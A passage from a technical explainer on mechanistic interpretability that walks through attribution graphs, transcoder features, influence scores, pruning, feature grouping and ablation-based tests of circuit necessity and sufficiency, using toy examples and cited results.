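| Token 2 | F2 | – | – | 1.0 |
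| F1 | F3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| F2 | F3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error | F3 | – | – | 0.5 |
| F3 | Logit | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| F1 | Logit | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| F2 | Logit | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The input to F3 is 3.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.0, which is above the threshold, so F3 is active at 4. The logit is 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. F2 lowers the logit by 0.5 directly and raises it by 0.25 through F3 (0.5 of input times a weight of 0.5).

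If we halve F1 from 2 to 1, its edge into F3 falls to 1.5, F3 falls to 2.5, and the logit becomes 1.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 1.0. The weights in the table predict this correctly because F3 is still above its threshold. If we cut F1 to 0.2 instead, the input to F3 is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is below the threshold, so F3 switches off. The weights alone predict a logit of 0.2, but the local replacement model gives −0.45.

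The original model could give yet another value. The local replacement model holds the error node at 0.5, but the real MLP layer would respond to the change in F1, and its new output might differ from the transcoder's by another amount. The attention weights might also change.

### Choosing the output to explain

Every graph starts from a target, usually the logit of the token the model produced. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from the token's own removes anything that raises all logits equally, because an equal rise doesn't change the probabilities.

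A single logit can still be too broad a target. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows it. The 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an". Its graph contains features for "accountant", which feed features that promote "an". But only a small share of the influence passes through these planning features. Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the rest passes through features that promote articles in general, raising both "a" and "an".

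Using the difference between the "an" and "a" logits as the target helps explain why the model chose "an" over "a". The target vector is then the unembedding vector of "an" minus that of "a", and each edge into the target is the difference between the edges into the two logits. Features that promote both articles equally therefore cancel out. The "an" logit alone is a better target for explaining why the model produced an article at all.

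One graph also covers only one token of a longer answer. To study rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen took couplets the models had already completed, supplied the text up to the last rhyming word and traced back from that word. Some behaviours, such as pursuing a hidden goal, may have no decisive token. For these, they suggest tracing back from a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the behaviour.

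Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tried this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that find a direction in the residual stream separating, for example, toxic texts from harmless ones. One of their examples is a harassment report that quotes abuse. A model might predict the harmless word "removed" next, and a graph for that word would not necessarily show how the model recognised the abuse.

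In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the features that appeared only in the graphs for the toxicity probe lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Switching off the features that appeared only in the next-token graphs changed the token on every prompt and left the score at 101.8. Some of this separation follows from the design, because each set leaves out the features that the two graphs share. The truthfulness results were less clear. Removing the truthfulness probe's features changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts in Gemma, and in Llama-3.2-1B it left the truthfulness score almost unchanged. The toxicity result is still a good reason to choose the target before tracing, since a graph for the wrong target can miss most of the features that matter.

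### circuit-tracer in practice

The open-source library circuit-tracer carries out all these steps. Anthropic credits it to two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. The user specifies a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, and the library returns a table of all the edge weights. By default, it traces from the fewest top logits that cover 95% of the next-token probability, up to ten. Users can trace from a logit difference instead.

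Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found Texas features in the graph for the Dallas question and California features in the graph for the same question about Oakland. They then multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%.

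Using per-layer transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen compute a graph in a few seconds on Qwen-3 0.6B and in a minute or two on Qwen-3 14B. They save time partly by running backward passes for at most 7,500 feature nodes, the library's default. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so the number of possible edges grows with the square of that length. A full table of edges between 7,500 features has about 56 million entries, and one for 75,000 features would have 5.6 billion.

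To decide which features to trace, the library repeatedly estimates each one's influence score, a measure of its total effect on the output. Hanna and Ameisen consider the features left untraced unlikely to matter. That seems reasonable for short prompts, but on a long one the cap on traced features could exclude many that each have a small effect. Computing time also rises quickly with the number of positions. The image generator that Mazur and colleagues studied has 1,536 positions, and one graph with a limit of 1,000 backward passes took about 40 minutes on an H100.

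Memory is often the tighter constraint, since a model's transcoders can be much larger than the model itself. The library therefore keeps the decoder vectors on disk and loads them as needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. Gemma-2 2B also runs on Google's free Colab service, and Neuronpedia generates graphs for it and for Qwen-3 4B.

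The library's 2025 paper covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the list of supported models has since grown. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public Python package index, lists transcoders for models as large as Gemma-3 27B and a CLT for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. The PyPI release comes from a fork, a separately maintained copy of the code, so anyone reproducing a published graph should check which version produced it.

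Even for a short prompt, the finished graph can have millions of edges, far too many for anyone to read.

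## Reducing the graph to a small set of features

Researchers make the graph readable in two stages. Software first prunes the graph, using a fixed rule to remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. People, or increasingly other language models, then merge the remaining features into a few labelled groups. This second stage depends on judgement, and most of the known mistakes occur in it.

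### Influence scores

An edge represents only a direct effect, so ranking features by their edges into the output would miss those that affect it only through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by an influence score that includes every path from a node to the output.

They first replace every edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. The inputs of each node then sum to 1. Let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. The matrix $A^2$ contains the summed strengths of all two-edge paths, $A^3$ those of all three-edge paths, and so on. The total is

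$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself because edges only run forwards. The influence scores are in the row of $B$ that belongs to the output. If the graph has several outputs, the score is an average of their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

In the toy graph with three features, the edges into the logit have weights of 2.0 from F3, 0.5 from F1 and −0.5 from F2. Their absolute values add up to 3.0, so their shares are 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. F3 gets 0.75 of its input from F1 and 0.125 each from F2 and the error node.

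| Node | Direct share | Share through F3 | Influence score | Net effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.167 | 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.500 | 0.667 | +2.0 |
| F3 | 0.667 | – | 0.667 | +2.0 |
| F2 | 0.167 | 0.667 × 0.125 = 0.083 | 0.250 | −0.25 |
| Error | 0 | 0.667 × 0.125 = 0.083 | 0.083 | +0.25 |

The last column, calculated from the signed edges, shows the net effects, which the scores do not. F2's net effect is to lower the logit, but its score adds the sizes of its negative direct effect and its positive indirect effect. Its score is therefore three times the error node's, although their net effects are the same size. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. F2 would then score 0.1, and its direct effect would not be counted. Absolute values keep strong inhibitors near the top of the ranking, but the signed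 edges are still needed to tell whether a feature raises or lowers the logit.

In tests on the original model, a feature's influence score predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output did.

### Pruning

The software sorts the nodes by influence score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. In the toy graph, we always keep the tokens and the output, and the other four scores add up to 1.667. F1 and F3 make up exactly 80% of that, so the software removes F2 and the error node. The pruned graph shows two features raising the logit and no sign that anything was lowering it.

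The software then prunes the edges. It scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share of the target node's input by the target's influence score, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to 98% of the total. This step keeps all four remaining edges in the toy graph. In real graphs, the two steps together typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

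Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. Other groups have used different thresholds. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used 80% for nodes and 95% for edges, but pruned the graphs in one figure at 50%. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used node thresholds of 70% and 40% on Gemma-2-2B. The 70% threshold left about 585 features per graph, but only 27 nodes in one of Anthropic's graphs. Readers can therefore infer very little about a graph's size or detail from the threshold alone.

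### How much of the output the graph accounts for

The influence score works like credit passed back from the output. The output starts with a credit of 1, which is split among its inputs in proportion to their shares. Each input's credit is then split the same way, until all of it reaches either tokens or error nodes, where the trace stops. The replacement score is the fraction that reaches tokens. In the unpruned toy graph, token 1 receives 0.667 and token 2 receives 0.25, so the replacement score is 0.917. The remaining 0.083 goes to the error node.

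The graph completeness score looks at one step at a time. For every node $t$ that has inputs, it takes the share of the input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares using the influence scores $w_t$ as weights:

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t \left(1 - \sum_{e} A_{te}\right)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $e$ runs over the error nodes, and the weight of an output is its probability, or 1 if there is only one output. In the toy graph, only F3 receives input from an error node, so the score is 1 − (0.667 × 0.125)/2.583, or about 0.97.

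Pruned nodes count as errors in both scores. Removing F2 and the error node from the toy graph lowers the replacement score to 0.67 and the graph completeness score to 0.86. Ameisen and colleagues show the same trade-off on a real prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which their 18-layer model completes with "SG".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
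| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the displayed nodes already comes from sources that are not displayed.

The two scores can differ greatly for the same graph. In the earlier comparison of CLTs with per-layer transcoders (prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", answer "telephone"), only the replacement scores were far apart. A rough calculation links this gap to path length. The CLT's replacement score of 0.61 corresponds to paths of about 2.2 steps if every step keeps 80% of the influence, and the per-layer score of 0.37 corresponds to four steps if every step keeps 78%. These lengths are close to the averages that Ameisen and colleagues measured on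 a different prompt. The replacement score is the better guide for following the computation from the prompt to the answer, because it falls with every step in the path.

Neither score measures whether a person can understand the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph made of all the model's neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, since it has no error nodes. Comparing neurons with transcoder features becomes informative when both have to be sparse. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units, one public set of transcoders for Google's Gemma models scored higher than the neurons, but transcoders trained with TopK did not.

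### Merging features into supernodes

Even 55 nodes are too many to describe in a paragraph, and many of them do nearly the same thing. Large CLTs in particular split a concept such as "say 'during'" into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues merge these features into supernodes.

Ameisen and colleagues group features into a supernode if they are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. Ideally, the features in a supernode raise each other's activations and affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried to group features automatically by clustering them according to their decoder vectors or their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

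Which features belong in a supernode depends on the prompt. The model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One supernode for this prompt contains features for "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities and several polysemantic features. One of the polysemantic features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Including it is reasonable here because "synergy" does not occur in the prompt, but the supernode's label would be wrong for that feature in many other texts.

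The arrows between supernodes are averages. The edge from a group $S$ to a group $T$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

where $f_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside $T$. A feature that mostly repeats a signal from other members of its own group therefore counts for little. Like any average, the result can hide members that behave differently from the rest.

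### Labels and how they go wrong

Features in early layers are the easiest to label, because they usually respond to a particular word. Many features in late layers are also easy to label, because they promote a particular word, and researchers give them names such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so Ameisen and colleagues label them partly by looking at the features each one connects to. This is useful but somewhat circular. If a researcher names a feature after its neighbours in the graph, the name's fit with those neighbours is not independent evidence for the graph.

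The addition feature that the researchers mislabelled "the sum ends in 5" shows how much can depend on one label. They had chosen it because such numbers came next in the texts that activated the feature. The wrong label and the right one, a 6 + 9 detector, imply different mechanisms, and for a feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers, only the narrower one is possible. The contributions of the two numbers to such a feature's input simply add up, so its inputs $h$ satisfy

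$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate the feature, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must activate it too, although neither sum is 5. A general detector of sums therefore needs an intermediate step. In Haiku, features for particular pairs of digits provide this step, and features for the sum build on them. With the wrong label, the graph would have shown the model finding the last digit in one step.

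Text examples also led Ameisen and colleagues to mix up features that respond to rough magnitudes on different scales. And they had trouble telling whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just appeared to because those inputs were common in the text samples.

### Grouping with probe prompts

Labelling a graph by hand takes one to two hours. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates this by testing each feature on a few new sentences, called probes. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similarly structured probes about them. One probe for the Dallas prompt is "A state in the United States is Texas". The software then records which word activates each feature most strongly in each probe.

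The software applies fixed rules to this record to label each feature. If a feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, it counts as a detector for that word. If it peaks on words such as "is" or "the" and is in layer 7 or later, it is labelled "say X", where X is the nearby content word. Features with diffuse activity count as markers of a relationship, and most others count as detectors of a broader concept. The software then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode.

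Probes can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 is active on the word "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes, it also responds to "as" and "the", and by far most strongly to "the" in "the capital city". The rules label it "say capital". This label is better but imperfect, because the feature also responds strongly to "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", where the next word is not "capital".

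For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, the method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes. These features alone give a graph completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person had earlier picked 21 features for the same prompt and arranged them in five supernodes, which scored 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic grouping accounts for more of the graph but uses about 22 times as many features.

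To check the labels, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. They suppressed the features labelled with one state, its city and its capital, and amplified the corresponding features from another state's graph. With Dallas as the target, this changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states. Amplifying the 21 hand-picked features worked for 38. Random features never worked, and features selected only for their high influence worked for at most six. Over all 2,450 pairs of states, the labelled features worked in 72.8%. The method did about as well for book authors (77.8%), but worse for company founders (41.7%) and worst for painters (18.9%).

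These tests show that the labels contain information that influence scores lack. However, the tests are easier to pass than the success rates suggest, because the rates count only the best attempt for each pair. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features and, if the first amplification failed, searched for one that worked. They also searched for the random and high-influence features, so the comparison is fair. Some combinations also include features such as "say Austin", which promote the word "Austin" by definition, so amplifying them provides little evidence about whether the model normally reaches the answer through Texas. Birardi and Paulo tuned their thresholds on a few pilot graphs and did not test how much the groups change with other thresholds.

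### Grouping by effects or by descriptions

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what they do across a set of prompts. They compare two neurons by how strongly each depends on every input token, and by how much each raises or lowers every likely output. If $a$ is the similarity of the inputs and $c$ the similarity of the effects, with negative values set to zero, the overall similarity is

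$$\frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

This value is high only if both parts are high, and it is zero for neurons with opposite effects. The rule addresses the problem with F2 in the toy graph because it separates neurons that lower an output from those that raise it. With 64 groups, almost no pair of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, whereas a standard clustering method on the same data produced such pairs 22.5% of the time. On the Dallas question, the new method found a separate group of neurons that suppresses southern capitals. When Arora and colleagues switched it off, the probability of "Austin" rose from 96.5% to 98.4%.

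They also scored written descriptions by asking a language model to predict a group's behaviour from the description alone. Predictions of what activates a group had a correlation with the real values of 0.78 when based on an expert's descriptions and 0.77 when based on descriptions written by a language model. For predictions of a group's effects on the output, the correlations were 0.65 with the expert's descriptions and 0.81 with the language model's. The comparison involves only eight groups from one circuit, and the expert's descriptions may have suited the predicting model less well.

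Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. A language model writes a short description of each feature, based on five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the unstated state or country. To test the groups, they gave a model ten features and had it pick the one that belonged to a given group. The model picked correctly 81% of the time for groups the method had made from each graph's 50 most influential features, and 67% of the time for groups people had made.

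A test on addition shows that such scores can be high even when the groups explain little. Patel and colleagues ran the method on about 200 sums and obtained 1,885 supernodes. Only 12 of them named any arithmetic mechanism, and most named a digit or symbol in the prompt. Yet in a sample of these graphs the model could pick out the right feature 87% of the time. The groups were coherent but nearly useless for explaining how the model adds. This is unsurprising because the method has no access to the edges, the layers or the positions of the features, and the people who worked out the mechanism needed to see how each feature behaved on every sum. Automatic labels seem good enough for finding graphs that deserve attention, but a claim about a mechanism still needs someone to examine the features behind it.

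### What the simplified diagrams omit

The diagrams in Anthropic's papers are much smaller than its pruned graphs. They typically show about a dozen supernodes, which the researchers chose because they seemed the most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether these selections are sufficient to explain the output, because they had left out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that signals "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt. A selection without such features would probably do badly on any test of sufficiency, even if it correctly showed how the model finds the last digit. The researchers suggest comparing similar prompts and discounting the features that all of them share, but they left this to later work. They also did not measure how coherent their supernodes are, and they invite readers to judge the groupings for themselves.

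The reason is sound, but a graph completeness score of 0.70 describes the pruned graph, not the diagram of a dozen boxes drawn from it. Researchers could partly address this by computing the completeness and replacement scores for the features in the diagram alone, counting everything else as error. For example, the 21 hand-picked features for the Dallas prompt have a replacement score of 0.30, which means that 70% of the influence on "Austin" passes through at least one node outside the diagram. That score still comes from the local replacement model, so it doesn't show whether the original model would answer "Austin" with only those 21 features working.

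## Defining necessity and sufficiency and choosing the ablation

Researchers test necessity and sufficiency by ablation, replacing the activations of some units with values that carry less information and measuring how the output changes. Those 21 features are sufficient for the answer "Austin" if the original model still gives it when everything else is ablated. They are necessary if the model stops giving it when only they are ablated.

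A transcoder feature is not a component of the original model, so the software ablates it by editing the real output of the MLP layer. To change the feature's activation from $a$ to $a'$, it adds $(a' - a)\,d$ to that output, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. With a CLT, it does this at every layer the feature writes to.

### The two scores

Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, averaged over a set of prompts. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues compute

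$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model, $m(C)$ the value with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ the value with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a sufficiency score of 1 and a necessity score of 0.

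Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If it is 4.6 with everything except the circuit ablated, the sufficiency score is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If it is 3 with only the circuit ablated, the necessity score is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. This circuit can produce most of the behaviour by itself, but half of the behaviour survives without it, so other parts of the model must be able to contribute to the behaviour.

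Researchers call the sufficiency score faithfulness and the necessity score completeness, but both words have other meanings. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that the replacement model reaches its output by the same steps as the original. The graph completeness score comes from the local replacement model and is best at 1, while completeness in the sense of necessity is best at 0, as *RelP* (2025) notes. A completeness of 0 can therefore describe a perfect circuit on the necessity score or a graph made entirely of errors on the graph score.

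### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose an output of 1 depends on two features, A and B, and falls to 0 when both are ablated. A researcher has found only A and tests it alone.

| How A and B combine | Necessity score of A (best: 0) | Sufficiency score of A (best: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the output needs both | 0 | 0 |
| OR: either one is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Sum: each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

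With AND, A passes the necessity test perfectly and fails the sufficiency test completely. With OR, the results are reversed. The set containing both features gets perfect scores in all three cases. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) describes the same two situations in real circuits. A circuit that performs only part of a task can be necessary but not sufficient, while a circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere can be sufficient but not necessary. If the direct path from Dallas to Austin and the path through Texas are each enough to produce the answer, the Texas features will fail a necessity test even though the model uses them.

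A search that optimises only sufficiency or only necessity will therefore miss features. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), the smallest circuit with the best sufficiency contains every input to each AND but only one to each OR, while the smallest circuit with the best necessity contains every input to each OR but only one to each AND. Both circuits contain every input to a sum.

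*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that testing features one at a time can similarly miss features that matter. Ablating one of two inputs breaks an AND but leaves an OR intact, so neither input to the OR seems to matter. Starting with both inputs ablated and restoring one reveals both inputs to an OR but neither input to an AND. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) links restoring with sufficiency for this reason. But restoring a circuit is an easier test to pass than keeping it and ablating the rest, because units outside the circuit can respond to the restored signal and help produce the answer.

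### Stronger completeness, and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter criterion, also called completeness. The paper studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper's circuit for this task has 26 attention heads. The average logit difference between the two names is 3.56 in the full model and differs from this by 0.46 when only the circuit is working, so the paper reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

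Their completeness criterion requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. When $K$ is empty, this compares the circuit with the intact model, which is the sufficiency test. When $K$ is the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated model with the model that lacks only the circuit, which is the necessity test. The other subsets can reveal overlaps that neither test would catch.

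A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, and the differences were all small. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the difference as large as possible. The difference reached 3.09, so the circuit fails its strictest test. This is partly because GPT-2 small has backup heads, which take over when others are ablated. Chang and Bergen suggest that the plain necessity and sufficiency tests may be more useful in practice because researchers can carry them out.

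Both plain tests are trivial to pass with a large enough set, since the whole model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does. Minimality excludes this solution by requiring every unit in the circuit to matter. For each unit $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other circuit units for which

$$\left| F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \right|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of cases like OR, where removing A has no effect until B is gone. In the circuit for indirect objects, Wang and colleagues found a suitable $K$ for every head, but for some heads the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

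### Choosing the output measure and the prompts

The logit difference shows whether the model gives one answer a higher probability than another. It doesn't depend on other tokens, so it would stay the same if an ablation made "the" the most likely next token but left the gap between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. Probability does reflect such changes. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability is only 49%, because many other words could follow.

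A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

$$D = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

$P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the intact model, and $Q(t)$ is its probability after ablation. The divergence is positive if the distribution changes at all, even if the right answer becomes more likely. It therefore suits a claim that the circuit reproduces the model's whole prediction. The logit difference is better for a claim about why the model chose "Mary" over "John", and the logit difference used should match the target of the attribution graph.

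The prompts also affect the score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 that each contain 5% of the model's edges. A circuit found on prompts where the names appear in the order ABBA scored −0.12 for faithfulness on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the order BABA. A circuit found on BABA prompts scored −0.25 on ABBA prompts and 0.12 on BABA prompts. All four scores are poor, so these small circuits are weak evidence about the mechanism, but changing the order of the names changed each circuit's score by more than 0.3.

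Researchers should also choose the features on one set of prompts and test them on another. Arora and colleagues, studying subject-verb agreement, selected neurons on 300 prompt pairs and tested them on 40 others.

### Choosing what to ablate

Ablating a feature changes what every later unit receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what one particular unit receives and leaves the feature's other effects intact. Feature ablation is therefore the appropriate test of whether certain features matter, and edge ablation of the arrows between them. Ablating whole paths from the prompt to the output would be more specific still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

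Each feature node in an attribution graph belongs to one token, so ablating the Texas features at every token tests a broader claim than the graph makes. A sufficiency test that leaves the features intact at every token also tests a broader claim, because they may contribute at tokens where the graph does not include them.

Researchers must also decide how to treat the error terms of sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues included these terms in a circuit if their attribution scores were high enough. This is a fair way to compare circuits of different sizes, but a circuit with large error terms can be sufficient without explaining much.

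The last question is how much of the model outside the circuit to leave running. Ablating all of it can also remove basic parts that the circuit depends on, like the "this is a math problem" feature that Ameisen and colleagues left out of their addition diagram. Chang and Bergen propose instead adding the circuit to a small subnetwork with known behaviour, and suggest one that predicts each token only from the one before it. In Pythia 1B, such a subnetwork has 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters, and its losses correlate at 0.96 with those of a simple table of token pairs. Adding other circuits to this subnetwork would make a sufficiency test less artificial, but the paper leaves those tests to later work.

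### Choosing the replacement value

| Replacement value | What it preserves | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | nothing from the unit | Does the model need any signal from this unit? |
| Mean over a set of prompts | whatever those prompts have in common | Does the model need the information that varies among these prompts? |
| Value on a random other prompt | a realistic activation, with the wrong information | Does the output stay the same if this unit carries information about another prompt? |
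| Value on a matched prompt | everything the two prompts share | Does this unit carry the difference between the two prompts? |
| Optimised constant | no information about the individual prompt | How well could the rest of the model do without information from this unit? |

Suppose a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit for the Dallas question. If the ablated units are set to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model name a capital at all. If they are set to their means over questions about many cities, they can still carry the information that the answer is a capital, so the circuit only has to determine which one. If they are set to their values from the same question about Oakland, the circuit only has to account for the difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento".

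Wang and colleagues chose means because zero is an arbitrary value for an attention head, and later units may depend on the head's average output. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information that one name occurs twice, and did so within each sentence template to preserve the grammar. But a mean can be a value that never occurs, such as 5 for a unit that is always at either 0 or 10. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this kind of problem, with both zeros and means, as a reason to use values from real inputs. Zero is less arbitrary for transcoder features, because almost all of them are at zero on any given token. Multiplying a feature by −1 or −4, as in the earlier steering experiments, goes beyond ablation and gives the feature values it never takes.

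Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a value from the Oakland prompt deletes the signal for Texas and adds one for California. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace each unit with the constant that does the least harm:

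$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M_a(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with the unit set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far this is from the normal output $M(x)$. The search for the constant uses gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement does the average of the damage done by the constants it might pick, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best one.

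For the median component on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacing the component's value with zeros, 18% as much as using values from random prompts and 33% as much as using the mean. Most of the damage measured by these older methods was therefore spoofing. Using the value from a matched prompt came much closer, with optimal ablation doing 89% as much damage. The choice of ablation also affects how good a circuit looks. Under the older methods, automatically optimised circuits had about 85% lower loss than the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand, despite having fewer edges. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss.

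In a sufficiency test, false signals from the ablated units (spoofing) usually make the circuit look worse than it is. In a necessity test, they add to the damage and make the circuit look more important than it is, so evidence of necessity is more convincing when the ablation introduces few false signals.

Optimal ablation can't be used with one prompt, however. The least harmful constant for a single prompt is the unit's original value, so the ablation would change nothing. The same is true of a mean over one prompt. Testing a single attribution graph with either method therefore requires a set of related prompts with different answers. If the answer to all of them were "Austin", the constants could supply it.

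### How much the choices moved one score

These choices were still far from standard when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the circuit for indirect objects, changing the procedure a little at a time. The original 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with their means, at the token positions the circuit specifies.

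| Change in procedure | Effect on the percentage of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from another prompt instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Test on BABA prompts instead of ABBA | Higher |
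| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Much higher |

The first change is the most troubling because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges. Ablating edges at the specified positions matches their hypothesis most closely, and it made the circuit's preference for the right name stronger than the full model's.

The last change is whether to divide before or after averaging. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 in the full model, and 2 and 0.3 with only the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives 56%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 300%, gives 175%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

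Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. In one, Pythia 2.8B names an athlete's sport from three options. Replacing everything with mean values reduced accuracy to about a third, which is chance. Replacing everything with values from other prompts reduced it to 0%, because each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The normalised scores correct for part of this difference by subtracting $m(\varnothing)$, as long as the researcher measures $m(\varnothing)$ with the same kind of ablation.

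The replacement value can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, while replacing it with zero breaks the program. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit only when the replacement value is zero. Earlier researchers had graded three search algorithms against the circuit for zeros, although the algorithms used values from other prompts. When graded against the circuit for values from other prompts, the edge-scoring versions of all three algorithms found it perfectly.

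### Causal scrubbing

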